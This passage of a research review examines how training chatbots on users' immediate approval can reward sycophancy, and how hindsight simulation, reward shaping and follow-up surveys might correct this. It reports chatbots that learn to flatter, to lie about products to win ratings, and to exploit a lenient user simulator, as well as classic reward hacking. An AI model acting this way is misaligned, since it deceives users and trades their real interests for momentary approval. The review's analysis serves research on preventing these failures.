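The study has important weaknesses. Users chose which conversations to rate, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a better answer. Over 95% of the language model's grades were within one level of a human grader's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. For example, a person who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be delegating as they wish to.

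### Benefits and null results

Two large trials found no lasting effect, and none of this shows that chatbots are bad for people on average. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being at the end of their month. The estimated effect of friendliness on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which makes even a modest average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely.

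Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics for a month had improved, while those who discussed their emotions had stayed the same. This suggests that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something more beneficial, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

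Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults either to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or to chat with it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, including 62% of those who had described their problem as very serious. Immediately after the conversation, well-being was lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared, and similar proportions of each group had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety.

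This is a null result for advice, but it also shows how an immediate measure can mislead. A reward model trained on people's mood straight after a conversation would learn to favour changing the subject from their problems to their hobbies. The follow-up gives no support for that, and little for discussing the problem either, since the people who received advice felt no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

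The trial involved one short conversation per person, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. They also compared two topics with the same model, so the trial can't show how a sycophantic adviser would compare with a frank one. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice that came with flattery, although sycophancy overall made no clear difference. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues which suggests that people don't follow AI uncritically, as few participants adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

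There is also evidence of benefits. Denton and colleagues cite *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, in which De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and kept doing so over a week. Denton and colleagues also report longer-term gains among people who already have a moderate number of friends. A week is too short to test for dependence, but relief from loneliness is itself a benefit on any theory of well-being that gives weight to feelings.

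AI advice may be better than the work on sycophancy suggests. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results. A model can supply the information and encouragement that someone needs when they ask how to sleep better, but someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly may need to hear that they did.

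The studies support a fairly narrow claim, that people tend to overrate answers that side with them or offer closeness, especially in conversations about other people. Outside such conversations, immediate approval may be a reasonable guide to people's longer-term interests.

### Do reward models learn to favour these answers?

In principle, a small bias in the labels is enough. Suppose that 55 labellers in 100 prefer a flattering reply to a frank one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is

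$$r_{\text{flattering}} - r_{\text{frank}} = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$$

If the starting model gives the two replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. The chatbot then flatters 88% of the time, although 45% of labellers wanted frankness.

Some evidence suggests that reward models pick up such biases when facts are at stake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

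Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study includes a more relevant test, with a mixed result. They tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision. For each prompt, they drew up to 32 answers from Claude and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more candidates should make the selected answers more disempowering if the reward model favours such answers, and less so if it penalises them.

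The share of disempowering answers barely changed in either direction. This reward model had not learned the bias in users' thumbs ratings, but it would not have corrected the behaviour either. The researchers chose prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, so the test does not represent ordinary use. They also found that the model they used to classify the answers was inconsistent. The result is also weak evidence about reward models fitted only to users' approval, because this one had learned to score honesty and harmlessness as well.

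The behaviour of released models offers weaker evidence. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderately friendly version that people in their experiment found most engaging. Reward models trained on approval would produce this trend, but so would company decisions to make products friendlier. Many developers also train on examples generated from written principles, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's character comes from ratings.

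Reward models can probably learn to favour sycophancy, but it is less certain that they usually do. That depends largely on which labels developers collect and what else they train the reward model to score.

### Does the training itself cause harm?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which approval ratings seem to have made a product worse. The company released the update on 25 April, found that it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

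Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. Those results had the same weakness as the new reward, because users who enjoy flattery will approve of it both in training and in a trial.

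OpenAI was best placed to identify the cause, so its account is good evidence that training on approval can make a model more sycophantic. The evidence is not conclusive, because the company changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The account also describes how the model behaved but does not measure how it affected users.

A direct test would involve training one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on a longer-term measure, randomly assigning people to them and comparing their lives months later. None of the studies of real users described above did this. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots that endorsed or criticised the user, Kirk and colleagues altered a model's internal activity, and Sharma and colleagues observed a product already in use. The closest to a direct test is a simulated shopping experiment, in which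 training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied with worse purchases.

The argument that training causes harm therefore depends on combining results from separate studies. Users' ratings favour sycophantic replies, a policy trained on those ratings will probably give more of them, and people who receive them become less willing to apologise. Each step is plausible, but the combined effect could be much smaller than any one study suggests, because developers also use other signals and users also hear from friends who disagree with them. The narrow confidence intervals in the two UK trials also give reason to doubt that the average harm over a few weeks is large.

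Averages could still conceal serious harm to a few people. Cheng and colleagues mention cases of self-harm and suicide that people have linked to sycophantic AI, and these usually involve long, intense use by someone already in distress. The UK trials recruited from the general population, kept conversations short and monitored or filtered them for safety, so they were very unlikely to detect this kind of harm. Researchers cannot ethically assign someone in a crisis to a chatbot they expect to make things worse, so evidence about the most serious cases will probably have to come from records of ordinary use.

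## How can a reward model learn from outcomes that arrive later?

Suppose the man with the distant partner talks to a chatbot on 20 nights over six weeks and receives 300 replies. Two months later, he regrets how he handled the break-up and rates the chatbot's help 3 out of 10. By then he knows what happened, which he couldn't have known when giving a thumbs-up on the night. But a single rating doesn't show which of the 300 replies training should discourage. One soothing sentence in the first week may have led him to handle the break-up badly, or the replies may all have been sensible and he followed his brother's bad advice instead.

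Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later outcome. The crudest solution is to blame all 300 replies equally. Harmless replies would also appear in cases that ended well, so over enough conversations the errors in assigning blame would roughly cancel. The number of conversations needed grows with the number of replies and with how much other events in people's lives affect the outcome. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore drifts towards plentiful signals, such as engagement or immediate helpfulness, while the real goal goes unmeasured.

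*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a capable language model could find the sentence at fault by reading the transcripts. In its experiments, language models bought produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. When a restaurant's delivery fell short, it cut its orders over the following weeks. In 323 runs with such customers, nine models connected the falling orders to their own short deliveries only 21.4% of the time. In only 3.7% of runs did they make the connection and also promptly protect all their customers. In the clearest success, a model had protected two customers early on and then noticed that only the other four were ordering less. The man's single history does not provide such a comparison.

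### Showing the evaluator what happened

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shortens the delay instead of working out which earlier response caused a late outcome. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this simulated outcome, so the feedback applies to one short exchange.

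Their argument rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when it ends and $s$ the true state of the world. Let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit the user can expect from then on, given how someone in that state of mind will act. In slightly simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

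The foresight value averages over $b$, the user's beliefs about the world, which the chatbot has just influenced. The hindsight value instead averages over $P_W$, the predictions of a separate program, called a world model, that simulates what is likely to happen.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The cheapest set has no stated resolution and a 20% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is suitable and −1 if it isn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot admits that the resolution is unknown, the customer leaves, because he expects to lose 0.6 by buying. If the chatbot claims that the set is 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure, he expects to gain 0.9, so he buys it and rates the chatbot highly. Immediate ratings therefore reward the lie. Hindsight ratings are based on a simulated outcome instead. The simulator uses the 20% chance to draw the resolution,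 whatever the chatbot claimed, so the lie is worth −0.6 on average and the honest answer is worth 0.

The chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes because the evaluator no longer rates them. This holds only if the chatbot's claims do not influence the simulated facts, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's instructions when it predicts those facts. They add that even an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive, since the errors do not depend on what it told the user. That seems right about deception, but a consistent error would still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. If the world model wrongly predicted that nearly every couple who talk things over stay together, the chatbot would learn to recommend this to everyone.

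The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after $N$ steps, the estimated difference between two assistants can be wrong by up to $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible difference, where each step's benefits count $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step's. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 per week, the error can be up to 77% of that maximum when the simulation stops after four weeks, and about 7% when it stops after a year.

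### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated marketplace with ten kinds of product. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B played a customer choosing among three items, each with a price and eight features. The customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop that had served it better. It had to ask about the features, which the chatbots could see in full, although some entries were blank. For each kind of advice they tested, the researchers collected 10,000 of these preference labels for training, either before or after the customer learned the outcome.

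They also calculated each purchase's true utility. An unsuitable item scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest suitable item costs 450 and the customer pays 600, the score is 450/600, or 0.75. The score is simple enough to check by machine, but it treats an unsuitable toaster and an unsuitable television as equally bad.

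Training a small Llama 2 model on immediate ratings brought its satisfaction score to 0.97, while true utility fell to −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Since −1 is the lowest possible score, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable, and on average customers would have done better by leaving the shop. Training with hindsight gave a satisfaction score of only 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model replaced the large world model, which suggests that the simulation does not have to be very accurate in a setting this simple. Restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses showed the same pattern.

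The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
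| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that training on approval can make advice worse without users noticing at the time, and that showing evaluators the outcome can largely prevent it. But the median participant finished in just under five minutes, the researchers assigned the requirement, and nobody received a television. The study tested the effect of information about an outcome, without the weeks of living with it that shape a lasting preference.

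Feedback given in hindsight can also miss better options that the person never learned about. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a suitable one at $950, although another at $770 also qualified. The customer was satisfied because he learned about the machine he bought but not the cheaper one. The purchase still scored 770/950, or 0.81, on the researchers' measure. Career advice could have the same problem, because people find out how the job they took turned out but not how the other one would have.

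The method is also harder to extend to emotional advice, because in Liang and colleagues' formula the user's state of mind affects later benefits only by changing what the user does. That works for a television, whose resolution doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. But if a kind reply helps the man sleep, or a harsh one makes him ashamed for months, the feeling is part of the outcome. A world model that ignored the conversation would leave out these effects, while what the chatbot said could again bias a model that included it.

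### Markers, predicted endings and whole conversations

In a position paper without experiments, Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals for well-being, which differ mainly in cost. Their example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, but hearing it for weeks can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation.

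The easiest signal to collect is a set of markers that a judge can score on a single reply. Anderson and colleagues suggest checking whether the reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider another person's perspective and offers support without endorsing their interpretation. Psychologists have linked such behaviour to well-being. These markers are rubric items, so they could fit into existing training with little change. They also remove the delay, but only by assuming an answer to the credit-assignment problem, namely that replies with these features lead to better outcomes. Somebody still has to test that assumption, and test it again after training, because the chatbot may have learned to score well by adding a stock question such as "How do you think she sees it?" to every message.

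A value model provides a signal that takes more work to obtain. It reads part of a conversation and predicts how the conversation will end. It must be trained on conversations with recorded endings, but it can then score conversations without them. If the predicted chance that the man will later be glad of the advice drops from 50% to 40% after a reply, that reply gets some of the blame straight away.

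The hardest signal to collect is a direct comparison of complete conversations. An evaluator would choose the one that ended with less regret or greater clarity, and the developer could fit a reward model to those choices with the same logistic loss as for single answers. The developer wouldn't have to decide in advance which reply mattered. But each label has to wait until the outcome arrives, and the two conversations usually come from different people with different problems, so a difference in outcome may reflect their circumstances more than the chatbot's replies.

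### Faster feedback without a new goal

Using a value model's predictions as extra reward is risky, because extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. In the 1990s, researchers taught a program to ride a bicycle towards a goal and rewarded it for making progress. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. Similarly, a chatbot that earned a bonus whenever the user's mood improved, and lost nothing when it got worse, could learn to collect the bonus repeatedly by upsetting the user and then comforting them.

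Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. A developer first gives every state a number called its potential, $\Phi$, which might be the value model's prediction. As the lecture notes *Inverse RL* put it, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Going from a worse state to a better one earns a bonus, and going back costs the same amount, apart from discounting. Upsetting and then comforting someone therefore earns nothing.

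Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the predicted chance that the man will be glad starts at 0.50. A soothing reply lowers it to 0.40, then a frank one raises it to 0.55, so the bonuses are −0.10 and +0.15. When the conversation ends, the potential is set to 0 by convention, so the last bonus is −0.55. The three bonuses add up to −0.50, which is minus the starting potential. Any other sequence of replies from the same start would have the same total, so the bonuses can't change which conversation is best, just as the prompt-dependent term in DPO cancels when two answers share a prompt. But the bonuses provide feedback earlier, after each reply. If the man turns out to be glad, for a reward of 1, the final step earns only 0.45, which is the reward minus the 0.55 already predicted.

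This guarantee holds for any potential, even a poor one, because the original reward alone sets the goal, so shaping can't correct a badly chosen goal. If the original reward is whether the user renews a subscription, shaping helps the chatbot learn sooner how to win renewals. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend shaping for credit assignment and say that someone still has to specify the long-term goal.

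Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards and rescalings of the original reward are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the developer knows nothing more about the environment. A fixed bonus for an easily measured marker, such as a reply that invites the user to take another perspective, is not potential-based, so it makes inviting perspectives part of the goal. The developer may want that, but then inviting perspectives has to be worth rewarding in itself.

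### Rewards from simulated future turns

Developers can also estimate where a reply will lead by letting a simulated user continue the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in this way. They define the multiturn-aware reward of a reply $m$, after a conversation $h$, as

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\left[R^*(h, m, f)\right]$$

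where $f$ is a possible continuation. To estimate it, they have a language model play the user for the next few turns, score each resulting conversation and average the scores. The score $R^*$ combines success at the task with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

In one test, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words without giving details. One reply gave complete code but included steps the user hadn't asked for. The other asked which options the user wanted. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured the code. The multiturn-aware reward strongly favoured the question, because the simulated conversations that followed it ended with code that worked.

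Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a short document with one of three assistants. Their model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. But it also asked questions too often. On a separate test of clear and ambiguous questions, it answered the clear ones directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the original.

"Long-term" here means the end of a writing session. The researchers simulated at most three turns ahead, and the conversations lasted 28 minutes on average. Participants rated the whole conversation as it ended, so their ratings still measured momentary approval. Rewarding engagement is harmless when someone wants to finish a blog post, but it would be a poor choice for someone who comes back every night for comfort.

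Developers can combine scores for individual replies with scores for whole conversations. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a project called UserRL tried different combinations with simulated users. The best one let a mid-sized open model outperform proprietary models, and tests with people confirmed the result.

### How good are the simulated people?

Both hindsight simulation and multiturn rewards depend on a language model behaving like a user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and asking 283 people to compare them. When the simulator was a model that had only been told to act as a user, the assistant scored better and better with that simulator, but with real people it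 beat the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the trained assistant won 58% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user did not help unless it had learned from real messages.

Simulated users also tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than people, volunteered more information at the start and objected less when the assistant made a mistake. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulators also rated the conversations more highly than people did, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 overrated them by 18% of the scale.

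The two studies seem to disagree about the remedy. Simulators trained specifically to imitate people scored worse on Zhou and colleagues' index than ordinary large models, even though one of them, UserLM-8B, inspired the simulator that worked best for Suh and colleagues. The results may not really conflict, because the specialised models were small and the studies used different tasks. It may also be that sounding like a customer on the phone to an airline takes different skills from being useful for training.

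An overly kind simulator is a particular problem for hindsight feedback. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an assistant in training can learn to exploit a simulator's sycophancy to win its approval instead of completing the task. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people, and in all ten scenarios it preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 participants. But a simulator that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time, and shoppers with one clear requirement are probably easier to predict than people whose relationships are ending. None of these studies compared simulated feelings with what real people felt months later.

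Researchers are trying to improve user simulators' ratings as well as their dialogue. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training simulators to rate the assistant at every turn from the user's point of view. This could make credit assignment easier if the ratings match what real users would think.

### What recommender systems learned from return visits

Unlike the researchers behind these simulations, companies that recommend videos, products or images have real delayed outcomes, such as which users came back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, trains on this information. Return visits are rare, late and hard to attribute to any single recommendation, so the company uses surrogate outcomes, which are earlier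 measurements that stand in for a later one.

To find useful surrogates, Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked at what these people did on a given day and whether they were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were. A useful surrogate had to predict this increase in activity, appear during or soon after the session, and remain predictive after the researchers accounted for other behaviour. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth met these criteria. Light browsing across many topics at first seemed to predict the increase too, but after the researchers accounted for how much each person had seen, it predicted a lower chance of becoming more active.

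The resulting rewards raised engagement and retention in live experiments, and Pinterest now uses them in several parts of its service. This is the best evidence in this area that surrogates can make it practical to train on a real delayed outcome. However, the predictions behind the rewards are only modestly accurate. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, the screening model ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues describe the links between deeper activity, longer sessions and faster return as observational rather than causal. People may save images because they already like the service, in which case persuading others to save more would not bring them back.

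Wang and colleagues make a bigger assumption, that return visits are a sign of long-term value to the user. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, usage keeps rising until the user gains nothing from it. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, retention could be misleading. A man who sorts out his relationship has less reason to return, while one who has come to depend on nightly reassurance will keep coming back. A reward model fitted to retention would favour the conversations that led to this dependence.

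Another option is to ask people, because surveys can capture things that records of behaviour miss. Zhou and colleagues found that an automatic check of whether a customer-service task had succeeded had little relation to how people rated the service. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers again after days or weeks, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and questions about the decision at hand.

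### Missing answers, hidden causes and privacy

Many people will not answer a survey two months later, and those who don't may differ from those who do. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two chatbots. Later, 600 of chatbot A's users are glad of its advice and 400 regret it, while chatbot B's users are split evenly. If 30% of the glad users of either chatbot respond, but only 10% of A's unhappy users and 5% of B's, then 82% of A's responses are favourable and 86% of B's. The worse chatbot scores higher because a smaller share of its unhappy users respond. Sending reminders or paying people to respond can reduce this bias, but surveying more people at the same response rates would not.

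Even complete answers can mislead if the chatbot treats people differently depending on how severe their problems are. For example, it might suggest counselling to 90 of 100 people with severe problems and to 10 of 100 with mild ones.

| Glad of the advice later | Chatbot suggested counselling | Chatbot did not |
|---|---|---|
| Severe problems | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Mild problems | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
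| Everyone | 45 of 100 (45%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

The suggestion helps in both groups, but a value model without data on the severity of each person's problem would learn that the suggestion does harm. Statisticians call this confounding. *CALMRec* (Zhan, 2026) describes a version in recommender systems, where a system repeatedly shows someone the same kind of item, records the resulting clicks and attributes them to the person's taste rather than to its own choice of what to show.

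Zhan's correction gives more weight to cases that the system rarely produces. Weighting each person in the table by the inverse of their chance of getting the reply they got changes the overall figures to 65% with the suggestion and 55% without it, which is the right order. In Zhan's tests on simulated users, removing the correction reduced long-term value. The correction requires that every kind of person sometimes gets every kind of reply, and that the records contain everything that affected both the reply and the outcome. With a real chatbot, the records may lack the most important facts because the user never mentioned them. Assigning replies at random avoids this problem, but the ethical limits on experiments with people in distress apply here too.

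Following people up also means keeping a link between an intimate conversation and an identifiable person for months. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. They point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking. But relying on volunteers makes the problem of missing answers worse, because they may be unusually reflective or satisfied. Simulation needs no follow-up, but Suh and colleagues' best simulator had learned from real people's conversations.

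### Has anyone trained on lasting well-being?

None of the studies described here trained a chatbot on how people's lives went weeks or months later. Liang and colleagues measured benefit, but only minutes after the advice. Wang and colleagues waited weeks, but measured visits rather than benefit. Luettgau and colleagues followed up on people's well-being, but only to evaluate an existing model.

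The number of participants needed is probably one reason. A trial needs about 1,570 people using each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in well-being, even if everyone answers the follow-up. That is feasible, as the UK trials each recruited more than 2,000 people. But the trial produces only one comparison between two finished chatbots, while the InstructGPT team had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Anderson and colleagues suggest first using follow-ups to evaluate models, and using them as a training signal only where researchers have validated them.

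## Can a reward model learn what people feel?

People's feelings about a reply show up long before its effects on their lives, so a developer who can't wait months for outcomes might train a chatbot on feelings instead. This involves three separate tasks: predicting what a person will feel, rewarding an answer for the feeling it produces, and judging whether that feeling serves the person. A model can correctly predict that a soothing lie will cheer someone up, but rewarding the lie may still be bad for them. Models now predict feelings fairly well in simple cases, and training on predicted feelings has produced large gains on tests. Researchers have made much less progress on judging whether the feelings are good for people.

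### Predicting feelings

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) was an early large-scale attempt, using short videos. It introduced two datasets built from the reactions of paid online workers. For the first, Video Cognitive Empathy, workers watched 61,046 silent clips averaging 14 seconds. They chose which of 27 emotions, such as awe or awkwardness, each clip evoked most strongly, and rated the intensity from 1 to 10. About 13 people rated each clip, and the models learned to predict the whole spread of answers, because people react differently to the same clip. A prediction counted as correct if the model's top emotion was among the viewers' top three. The best model was correct 68.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing at random and 35.7% for always answering "amusement".

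For the second dataset, Video to Valence, nine workers judged which of two clips was more pleasant. The researchers fitted a scorer to these choices with the same logistic loss that RLHF uses, so it was in effect a reward model for pleasantness. It ranked 86.7% of pairs correctly, but put lists of three or four clips in the right order only 44.6% of the time. The figure for pairs overstates the scorer's accuracy because the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight of the nine workers agreed.

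Ranking these pairs by how much joy each clip evoked was only 51% accurate, barely better than chance. Using all 27 emotions raised accuracy to 89.6%, so a reward model that tracked only joy would miss much of what makes an experience pleasant. Mazeika and colleagues warned against using the data in real products or to predict individuals' feelings, since the labels describe the average reactions of a particular group of workers.

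More recent tests use text, so their scores are not comparable with these. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the reply that people rated higher 79.7% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task did so 78.0% of the time. People used the rating scale very differently but tended to agree on which of two replies was more empathetic. But the raters judged how empathetic a reply seemed, which may differ from how it would make someone in distress feel.

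### Using a simulated user's mood as the reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot directly on the predicted feelings of simulated users, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Before training, a language model writes each user a persona, with an age, a job and a way of speaking, and a story about what has gone wrong. Each user also has a hidden aim, such as having someone simply listen, being guided towards self-reflection or hearing that they are not at fault.

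After each of the chatbot's replies, DeepSeek-V3 works through a fixed series of questions. It considers what the reply was trying to express, whether this fits the hidden aim and how the character would feel about it. It then gives a number from −10 to 10, which the program adds to an emotion score between 0 and 100. DeepSeek-V3 uses the new score to write the character's next message, which is colder if the score is low. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls so low that the character leaves, or when the conversation reaches a limit on its length. The reward is the final score divided by 100:

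$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

If the score starts at 50 and the replies change it by +6, −4 and +8, it ends at 60 and the reward is 0.60.

Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning. This is a loose use of the word, since the only check is a language model's opinion, whereas in mathematics a program can check an answer against a known solution. The simulator's instructions also define emotion partly as how much the character is enjoying the conversation, so the score is close to simulated momentary approval.

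The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The best version, which planned each reply before writing it, improved greatly at emotional support and changed little on general tests.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, with simulated users | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Everyday chat, with simulated users | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Coding | 26.7 | 28.0 |
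| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The share of emotional-support conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The chatbot learned to praise users and respond to feelings they had only hinted at, but it still rarely gave advice.

These gains are hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing. Suh and colleagues found that a chatbot can keep improving with the simulator it was trained on without improving with real people. When Wang and colleagues tested their chatbot with a more reserved and demanding version of the simulator, it scored 59.6. That is still much higher than the original model's score on the easier test, so the chatbot probably learned something general. However, Wang and colleagues did not report a test with people.

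### Do simulated feelings track real ones?

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulator, provides most of the evidence for it. The paper reports that the simulator's emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess relationships such as that between counsellor and client. But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire using the character's inner thoughts, which by default DeepSeek-V3 had also written. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the model was consistent with itself.

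In a second test, four human annotators read 100 conversation excerpts, with the same background information as the simulator, and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with an individual annotator 85.3% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the simulator reacts as most people would expect. But the annotators were also guessing how a fictional character would feel, so the test could not show whether the simulator matches anyone's actual feelings.

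The test also covered only the direction of each mood change, but the reward depends on its size. If the simulator overestimates how much each instance of praise lifts a real person's mood by 2 points, a chatbot that praises the user in eight replies gains an extra 16 points, or 0.16 in reward. Training would then favour praise even though the simulator predicted the direction of every change correctly.

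In a better test, people with real problems would report their mood after each reply and again some weeks later. Researchers could then give the simulator each person's background and conversation and see how well it predicted those reports. The later reports matter because a score for one conversation wouldn't show changes like those in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, where friendly chatbots lost much of their early appeal.

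### Newer reward models for empathy

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to define empathy more fully in *PERM* by scoring a reply from both sides of the conversation. Their reward model assesses whether the reply responds to the person's feelings and expresses this well, and how the person would receive it. They report a gain of more than 10% over earlier methods on a test of emotional intelligence and a set of everyday conversations. In a blind study, 70% of preferences favoured their method's replies. This is stronger evidence than a simulator's score, but it still measures only which reply people like when they read it.

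Another weakness is that most reward models apply the same criteria throughout a conversation. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a new rubric as the conversation develops, covering how well a reply shows understanding of the person, responds to their feelings and offers help. Someone whose partner has just left might need a listener at first and, half an hour later, help working out where to sleep. The rubrics' priorities changed with the stage of the conversation and the user's emotions. This makes the reward more sensitive to what someone needs, provided the model has read the situation correctly.

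Shi and colleagues also tried training a small model with a reward centred on empathy. Its replies became more empathetic, but it became worse at recalling facts, less honest and slightly more sycophantic. They ran this experiment only once, so it is weak evidence on its own, but a larger body of evidence suggests that warmth and accuracy can conflict.

### Does training for warmth make a model less reliable?

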